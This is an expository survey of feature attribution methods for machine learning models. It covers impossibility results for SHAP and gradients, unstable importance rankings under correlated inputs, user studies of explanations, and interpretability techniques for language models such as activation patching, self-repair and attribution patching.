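The theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* depends on a rich class of models, so one response is to use simpler models. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) works out how simple they have to be. It compares all the models in a class that make the observed prediction with the subset that also have the observed explanation. The explanation is uninformative if, on a random sample of other inputs of any size, the subset can still produce every pattern of outputs that the full set can.

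| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with a limit on the slopes | Functions with limits on the slopes and on how fast they change |
| Gradient | All polynomials | Polynomials with limits on their degree and coefficients |
| SHAP, marginal rule | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees up to a fixed depth |

How much can be learned from a model's gradient depends on which functions the model could be. If it is known to be linear, its value and gradient at one point determine the whole function. But if it could also have tiny wiggles, too small to matter for predictions, its gradient at a point could be almost anything and is uninformative. By this standard, the smoothed maximum with a fixed sharpness has a usable gradient, since its slopes are at most 1 and change at a limited rate. The maximum does not, because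 its slopes jump between 0 and 1 at a tie.

The result for SHAP is more surprising because SHAP uses model outputs far from the input. Under the marginal rule, however, the SHAP values at a point depend only on the average output and on the outputs at points that share at least one exact coordinate with it. Randomly drawn inputs almost never share one, so a deep tree can produce any output in a tiny box around each of them while keeping the same SHAP values. This remains true for sums of one-input trees, even though SHAP recovers the terms of such a sum correctly, because a term's contribution at one value doesn't determine its contribution at other values.

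A tree with six levels of splits can have at most 64 different outputs. A large enough sample determines all of them, so the SHAP values rule out some ways the tree could behave.

The guarantee that SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth is weak, because an explanation counts as informative if it rules out even one pattern of outputs. Many models in practice also add up hundreds of small trees. A sum of 100 trees with six levels each is equivalent to one tree with up to 600 levels. SHAP is still technically informative for that tree because its depth is limited, but the proof needs a sample of more than 2⁶⁰⁰ points.

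Günther and colleagues suggest publishing extra information with an explanation, such as how stable the gradient is around the input. They concede that the lack of guarantees may not matter much for exploring data or debugging code. A developer who sees that a photograph's watermark gets most of the credit can remove the watermark and run the model again, so the attribution only has to suggest a good test. Guarantees matter more in legal and safety-critical settings, where the recipient may have to rely on the explanation alone.

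### Models that agree on predictions but not on reasons

Models with the same predictions can also have different attributions. In the earlier example of two scores that are always equal, four models always gave the same prediction, but the marginal rule split the credit differently for each. The data do not favour any of the four, so the explanation people get may depend on an arbitrary choice during development.

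Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, measured how often models that make the same prediction have different attributions, using 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models on 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the pairs that made the same prediction, the rank correlation between their SHAP values was below 0.5. In an illustration from criminal justice, two models both rate a defendant as high-risk. Prior convictions account for 38% of the rating in a model built from decision trees, while age ranks first, at 42%, in a logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum.

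Most of the disagreement was between different types of model. In a linear model, an input's SHAP value doesn't depend on the other inputs. A tree can learn interactions, such as experience counting for more in people with more education, and its SHAP values reflect them. Thackshanaramana argues that when the process behind the data contains an interaction, more data will not remove the disagreement between the two types.

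The 35.4% needs careful interpretation because the models gave the same yes-or-no classifications, but their scores could still be quite different. SHAP values usually explain the score, so part of the disagreement may be between models that were never very similar.

Thackshanaramana also argues that two models of the same type converge to the same explanation as the data grows, because they converge to the same function. This fails if one input is an exact copy of another. The data never includes cases where the copies differ, so adding more doesn't determine the model's output in those cases, and SHAP values under the marginal rule depend on that output. Strongly correlated inputs cause a milder version of the same problem.

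### Correlated inputs and rankings that reverse

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a theorem about rankings of inputs. They prove that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can have all of the following properties:

- It is faithful, meaning that it matches the order of importance in the model.
- It is stable, meaning that it stays the same when someone retrains the model.
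- It is complete, which here means that it ranks every pair of inputs without ties. This is unrelated to the requirement that shares add up to the change in output.

Suppose inputs A and B are nearly interchangeable, and two equally good models exist, one that relies more on A and one that relies more on B. A faithful ranking must put A first for the first model and B first for the second, but a stable ranking must use the same order for both. A ranking can therefore be both faithful and stable only if it ties A and B.

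Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. The core theorem assumes only that those two models exist. They derive this assumption from symmetry: if the training process treats two columns alike, either could end up favoured.

The wider set of 305 machine-checked theorems rests on 16 axioms, some of them specific to gradient boosting, which adds decision trees one at a time to correct earlier errors. One axiom is that an input's importance is proportional to how often the trees split on it. Another is that any input in a correlated group can be the first one chosen. From these and other axioms they derive that, for a correlation of ρ, the favoured input looks more important than its twin by a factor of

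1/(1 − ρ²)

This factor is about 1.3 when the correlation is 0.5 and 5.3 when it is 0.9. The computer check confirms that the formula follows from the axioms, but not that real boosting software satisfies them. Caraker and colleagues had to add a correction factor to make the formula fit their measurements. The problem also depends on the type of model. In random forests, which average trees trained separately, the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows.

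Retraining a model reverses the order of two interchangeable inputs' attributions up to half of the time. Caraker and colleagues describe a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income, which typically have a correlation of about 0.7 to 0.85 in magnitude. If the model were trained 20 times, each input might rank first in about half of the runs, so the main reason a lender gives for refusals could depend on the random seed. The researchers found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, and they think the true figure is higher because their test had limited power to detect milder cases.

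These results concern an input's average importance over many cases, not its share in a single output. A reversal can also be trivial. If two inputs have importances of 2.51 and 2.49, swapping those values changes the ranking but hardly changes the explanation. A reversal is more serious when one input looks several times as important as the other and retraining swaps their roles.

The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues is about how little a user can infer from shares that are complete and linear. Some later papers misdescribe it. Caraker and colleagues write that it rules out completeness and linearity together, and Sarpong and Commey write that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. But the Shapley value is both complete and linear.

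### Averaging over models or leaving pairs unranked

Caraker and colleagues' own remedy is to train many models with different random seeds and average the importances. They find that 25 models are enough to bring the rate of reversals below 1%. For a particular pair of inputs, the number of models needed is

2.71 · σ²/Δ²

rounded up, where Δ is the true gap in importance and σ is how much the measured gap varies between models. If the gap is half as large as this variation, 11 models are enough. If it is a tenth as large, the number is 271. When the inputs are truly interchangeable, the gap is zero and no number of models will separate them, so the method reports a tie.

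In the example of two identical scores, the models that each return a single score had marginal shares of (2.5, 0) and (0, 2.5). These shares average to (1.25, 1.25), the same as the shares for the maximum.

This is a sensible summary of what the data can support, but it doesn't describe either model. If a bank uses the model that reads only the first score, changing the second score would not affect the decision. A regulator who asks why that bank refused an applicant needs the attribution for the model it used, even if retraining would have produced a different model.

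A more cautious option is to report only the comparisons that hold in every good model. Thackshanaramana describes a 2023 proposal by Laberge and colleagues to combine competing explanations into a partial order, which ranks some pairs of inputs and leaves others unranked. If every good model gives income more weight than age, income ranks above age. If the order of income and debt differs between models, that pair stays unranked. This avoids the impossibility theorem by giving up a complete ranking. The result depends on which models count as good, since adding another can remove comparisons but never add them.

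Even agreement among models wouldn't show that an input is statistically related to the outcome. Suppose a model estimates the weight of a box's contents by subtracting the weight of the empty box from the total. If the total is 7 kilograms and the empty box weighs 2, their shares from a zero baseline are 7 and −2. The weight of the box may have no statistical relation to the weight of the contents, but the model needs it to correct the total. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists SHAP, integrated gradients, LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation among the methods that give suppressors credit. This credit correctly describes how the model uses the input, but it isn't evidence that the weights of the box and its contents are related.

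### Whether attributions help people

An explanation without formal guarantees could still improve people's decisions. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) with 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who judged whether cases were risky. The study covered 3,735 reviews across five datasets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health. It compared giving people no explanation with giving them one from each of eight versions of the Shapley value, which differed in how they left inputs out. The screen looked the same for every version.

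None of the versions reliably improved accuracy. The odds of a correct decision ranged from 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds without an explanation. The margins of error are wide, so a moderate benefit is still possible. For the version with the best result, the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.7. Accuracy depended much more on how far off the model's score was.

The odds of people reporting higher confidence were 1.58 times as high with the conditional rule as with no explanation, and 1.49 times as high with a baseline of average values. Because people became surer without becoming more accurate, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

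Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that the usual technical tests of attributions were a poor guide to people's reactions, though they still recommend the tests for debugging. A zero baseline did best on a test that removes the inputs with the most credit first, but participants found its explanations the least clear. Participants also tended to be less confident when explanations concentrated credit on a few inputs, although many researchers assume such explanations are easier to understand.

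Their participants worked with tables of data in a controlled setting, so the results may not apply to images or text, or to analysts who have used a tool for months. But earlier studies suggest something similar. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Hilde Weerts and colleagues that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. In another, by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw a simple, transparent model were better at predicting its outputs but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

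An attribution can suggest a good test for debugging a model, but it helps only if someone runs the test. Kumar and colleagues also cite a study by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for release. At one company, managers judged a model useful because its most important features matched their intuitions, and a data scientist put the surprising ones down to "a lot of complex math".

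*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the evidence on the effects of explanations as mixed. In several studies, explanations made people rely more on an AI system whether or not it was right, while in others they reduced excessive reliance and improved decisions.

The results may be mixed partly because explanations have more to add in some tasks than in others. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) estimates how much useful information an explanation contains beyond what people already use without it. The paper applied this measure to an earlier study in which people judged the sentiment of reviews, and found that most of the explanations had almost nothing to add on their own. Researchers could therefore have used the measure to predict, before the study began, that the explanations would not help. The paper recommends that researchers first test a small group without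 explanations, find out what information those people miss, and then choose explanations that supply it.

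## Redundant parts inside language models

Researchers also use attribution to study how language models work, by splitting credit among the model's own components. These are often redundant, so one component can make up for the loss of another. A transformer consists mainly of attention heads, which copy information from earlier words to later ones, and MLP layers, made up of simple units called neurons. Each component adds its output to a running total, and the model uses the final total to give every possible next word a score, called a logit.

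A common test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers subtract the logit for "John" from the logit for "Mary" and measure how much each component contributes to the difference.

### Breaking one part or restoring one part

The usual method is activation patching, which runs a model on two similar prompts and replaces a component's output in one run with its output from the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If a patch moves the answer from Rome towards Paris, the component carries information about the landmark. The second prompt works like a baseline, because a component that only detects that the text is English has the same output in both runs, so patching it changes nothing.

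Patching can either break part of a working run or restore part of a broken one. Noising replaces one part's output in a working run with its output from the corrupted prompt, while denoising replaces one part's output in a broken run with its output from the clean prompt. These tests correspond to removing or adding one input at a time, and they go wrong in the same way. If either of two parts is enough (an OR gate), breaking one has no effect and restoring one has the full effect. If both are needed (an AND gate), breaking one has the full effect and restoring one has none. If the parts' effects add up, both tests find each part's effect.

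Unlike ordinary inputs, components work in sequence. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that detects the two words together raises the logit for "Prize". Breaking either one ruins the answer. Restoring the head alone doesn't recover it, because "Peace" is still missing, but restoring the neuron alone does, because its restored output already reflects both words. So even when restoring one component fully recovers the answer, that component may still depend on others.

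Breaking a component (noising) is still a more common test than restoring one (denoising). *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, offers both but uses noising by default. A user who ran only the default would find no effect for either component in a redundant pair.

### What a search in one direction misses

A circuit is a set of components and connections that carries out a task. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, compare three ways of searching for one. They show what each finds when it works by breaking connections and meets an OR gate:

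- A greedy search, such as the one in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), tests connections in turn and permanently removes those that seem unimportant. It discards the first half of the OR, after which the second half becomes essential. Which half survives depends on the order of the search.
- A search that learns which connections to keep also ends up with one half, because keeping both would make the circuit larger without improving it. The result depends on the random starting values.
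- A search that estimates effects from gradients finds neither half.

Searching by restoring connections has the opposite problem, because it recovers OR gates completely but not AND gates. Chen and colleagues therefore ran both searches on GPT-2 small, an early language model. They labeled a connection AND if only the breaking search found it, OR if only the restoring search found it, and additive if both did. They checked these labels by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing two did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, and much more for additive gates. For OR gates, removing one did little.

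Combining both directions made circuits more complete. When Chen and colleagues deleted a circuit found this way from the model, performance fell further than when they deleted a circuit of the same size found only by breaking. The circuits also varied less between random seeds. On the Mary and John task, with 5,000 connections per circuit, two circuits disagreed on about 127 fewer connections on average with the greedy search and 510 fewer with the learned one. The reduction was only about 15 for the gradient search, which misses OR connections every time instead of picking one at random.

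However, the combined circuits were no better at reproducing the model's behaviour when run on their own. A circuit can therefore pass this test, the most common one, while leaving out every backup.

The labels also depend on a cut-off. Suppose two parts worth 5 and 4 feed a maximum. Breaking the first alone lowers the output by 1, and breaking the second alone changes nothing. If both are broken, restoring the first alone raises the output by 5, and restoring the second alone raises it by 4. If an effect must exceed 2 to count, both connections are labelled OR. If it must exceed 0.5, the first is labelled additive and the second OR. The proportions of the three gates also varied with the search method, so they are weak evidence about the model.

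OR gates almost always joined components that do the same job, such as attention heads that detect a repeated pattern, while AND gates usually joined components with different jobs.

### When other parts compensate

Researchers first noticed this kind of redundancy when they removed a component and the model's performance dropped less than expected. In the Mary and John task, removing the heads that copy the name "Mary" to the output led other heads to copy it instead. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found similar compensation after removing whole layers, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite its estimate that other parts compensated for about 70% of what was lost.

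In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this self-repair for single heads. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair. They found self-repair on ordinary text in many later heads across several models. The amount varied so much between words that they thought a single explanation was unlikely. Possibly 30% came from normalization, the step that divides the running total by its overall size. Removing a large contribution shrinks the total, so dividing by its smaller size enlarges what is left.

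The rest of the model can compensate for losing the main part in two different ways. A backup contributes nothing while the main part works and takes over when it fails. A counterweight always subtracts some of what the main part adds, so it has nothing to subtract once the main part is gone. If the main part directly adds 1 and the other part compensates for 0.7, a backup adds 0.7 only after the main part fails, while a counterweight subtracts 0.7 as long as the main part is present.

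| The other part is | Output when both work | Output without the main part | Output without the other part | Shapley values (main, other) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A backup | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.65, 0.35 |
| A counterweight | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.65, −0.35 |

Removing the main part lowers the output by 0.3 in both cases, and the main part's Shapley value is also the same in both, so only the test on the other part shows whether that part is a backup or a counterweight.

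Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is mostly the second kind. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judge whether statements are true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, they varied the strength of their signal, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the signal for the opposite verdict). A backup that switched on in an emergency would stay flat and then jump. They found that the contribution of a later part instead roughly followed a straight line:

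contribution = own + γλ

Of the 81 later parts tested, 68 followed the law, and 52 of those had a negative slope γ, meaning they contributed more to the correct verdict as the main signal weakened. In GPT-2 small, seven of ten heads in the Mary and John circuit followed the law, all with negative slopes.

The straight lines are good evidence against sudden switching, but a negative slope alone doesn't show that a part contributed negatively to the verdict in the normal run. In the table, a counterweight that contributes −0.7λ and a backup that contributes 0.7 − 0.7λ have the same slope, though the backup contributes nothing in a normal run (λ = 1). *Copy Suppression* (2023) had already reported both kinds in GPT-2 small. Some heads normally lower the score of the predicted name, and lower it less once the main heads are removed. Others have little negative effect before the removal and raise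 the name's score afterward.

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured how much each kind contributed in the larger GPT-2 XL. When they removed the ten most important name-copying heads, the rest of the model made up 0.97 logits of the loss. Heads that normally suppress the name supplied 0.32 of this by suppressing it less, other components supplied 0.51, and normalization supplied about 0.14.

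They also compared six models from the Pythia family, all trained on the same data. The heads they removed from each model had directly contributed 0.5 logits. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, recovered about 0.55 logits and did slightly better than before. The largest, with 12 billion, recovered only about 0.12. One reason is that the small model had more suppression to release, equal to about 25% of its normal logit difference compared with 5% in the large one. If this trend continues, removal scores would understate the importance of single components less in large models. But the evidence covers one simple task, and even the largest of these models is small by current standards.

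### Estimating the effects from gradients

Patching every component is expensive. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a 70-billion-parameter model has 2.7 billion neuron outputs to patch on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), each needing its own run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. For a component with clean output a and corrupted output a′, the estimate is

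(a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

where L is the measure of the model's answer and the slope comes from the clean run. This is gradient times input with the corrupted run as the baseline, and it fails in the same flat regions.

The softmax in attention has flat regions. Suppose a head chooses between two words, and the first word's score is 6 higher than the second's in the clean run and 6 lower in the corrupted run. The first word's weight falls from 0.998 to 0.002, a change of about −0.995. But the slope in the clean run is only 0.0025, and the score difference changes by −12, so attribution patching estimates a change of −12 · 0.0025, or about −0.03, which is 97% too small.

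*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) analyses another error, caused by redundancy inside attention. If two words carry the same information, lowering one word's attention score shifts attention to the other, so the output hardly changes. The gradient of the output with respect to that score is then near zero, even though the attention weights matter.

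Kramár and colleagues' improved version, AtP*, makes two changes. The one for saturated attention recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after it. In the example, it would use the true change of −0.995 in the attention weight.

The second change deals with effects that cancel. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of −0.9 through later layers, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a tenth, the estimated total falls to 0.01. AtP* repeats the backward pass with one layer blocked at a time and averages the absolute values of the results. A component whose effects cancel then gets a larger estimate when the layer responsible is blocked. Kramár and colleagues found that both changes reduced the number of important components missed, but they compared rankings and the computation needed for the search,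 not the size of the errors.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) report errors for 14 combinations of model and task. They average the error over the five components with the largest true effects and express it as a percentage of the range of true effects. For plain attribution patching, this average was between 7% and 69%. The table gives some of the results.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, 10 steps | Curvature correction, 5 steps |
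|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Mary and John | 18% | 3% | 3% |
| Pythia-410M, Mary and John | 22% | 17% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mary and John | 20% | too slow to run | 4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling facts | 52% | 41% | 41% |
| Pythia-410M, recalling facts | 69% | 64% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling facts | 53% | too slow to run | 49% |

Zhang and Wang's curvature correction also measures how the slope changes between a and a′. They found that most of the error came from the rest of the network's response to the patch, and that the curvature at the component itself was almost useless for predicting it. In GPT-2, plain attribution patching underestimated one head's effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th instead of 7th. The correction moved it up to 12th. Because a few components account for most of the error, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) patches those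 exactly and uses their errors to adjust the other estimates.

Zhang and Wang's version of integrated gradients moves one component's output from a to a′ while the rest of the input stays the same. By completeness, the result should approach that component's exact patching effect as the number of steps grows. The errors of 41% and 64% on factual recall are therefore surprisingly large, unless the model's output changes very abruptly somewhere between a and a′. Even a perfect estimate would give both halves of an OR gate zero, because breaking either half alone has no effect.

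*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) instead moves the whole prompt gradually from corrupted to clean and averages each component's slope along the way. If the two halves of an OR gate strengthen together, the output reaches its maximum halfway through. Each half's slope is 1 before that point and 0 after it, so each gets a credit of 1/2. This is a worse estimate of the effect of breaking one half, but a better guide to which components take part. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark of circuit searches, scored methods by how much of the model's performance their circuits recovered. Moving the prompt scored higher than moving the components' outputs layer by layer in nine of 11 settings and lower in one.

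### What attribution graphs hold fixed

Another approach is to make the model additive before dividing the credit. Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs for this purpose in 2025. They train a substitute for the MLP layers. Its units, called features, are easier to interpret than neurons, and only a few are active at a time. For a given prompt, they hold the attention weights and the normalization divisor at their values from the original run. They also add an error term for whatever the substitute gets wrong.

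With these quantities fixed, the input to each active feature is a sum of contributions from words, earlier features, error terms and constants, so nobody has to choose a rule for splitting interactions. Each contribution appears as an arrow in the graph.

The graph leaves out interactions that are still present in the model. It can show what information an attention head moved, but not why the head attended to a particular word. Propagation rules that treat attention weights as constants have the same limitation. Holding the normalization divisor constant also removes the part of self-repair that comes from normalization. The credit assigned to error terms remains unexplained.

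Inactive features make redundancy particularly hard to detect. For example, an OR gate can be written as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). When a and b are both 1, the ReLU is off, so it doesn't appear among the active features and the output seems to come from the constant. Neither a nor b gets an arrow, although the output would be 0 if both were off. To find such a gate, a researcher would have to switch off a and b together in the real model and check whether the output changes.

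### Shapley values for parts of a prompt

The words or sentences of a prompt can also share the credit for an answer. To split the credit, a user removes parts of the prompt, runs the model again and compares the answers. *Shapley in Context* (2026) does this for financial text with Baseline Shapley values and lists the amount of computation required as a notable limitation. Searching for a few important combinations, as described earlier, is one way to handle longer prompts.

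Shapley value theory assumes that v(S) is a fixed number, but language models usually pick each word by a weighted random draw, so the same prompt can produce different answers and different values of v(S). In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) work out which of the Shapley value's guarantees still hold. In their test, the parts of the prompt are a patient's symptoms, the model suggests a disease, and v(S) is the similarity between its answer given only the symptoms in S and its answer given all of them.

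Completeness fails if the model generates a new answer each time the formula uses v(S). With two symptoms, v(1) counts as +½ in the first symptom's share and −½ in the second's. These terms cancel if both use the same answer, but if the first draw gives 0.8 and the second gives 0.6, they leave an error of 0.1 in the total. Naudot and colleagues fix this by saving one answer for each set of symptoms and reusing it. For ten symptoms, this also cuts the number of runs from 10,240 to 1,024.

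Saving the answers makes the shares add up, but the shares still depend on one set of random draws. Naudot and colleagues note that the symmetry and dummy properties hold only if the observed outputs happen to match. A symptom the model ignores should get zero, but adding it means drawing a new answer, which might score 0.7 instead of 0.8. The symptom then gets credit or blame for a random difference. Averaging many answers for each set reduces this noise but requires more runs.

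They also test a method that needs less compute. It calculates Shapley values within a sliding window of neighbouring parts and always keeps everything outside the window. This method violates completeness and symmetry, and it can miss redundancy altogether. Suppose a prompt mentions "fever" at the start and "high temperature" at the end, and either is enough for the diagnosis. If no window contains both, one is always present when the method removes the other, so both get zero credit.
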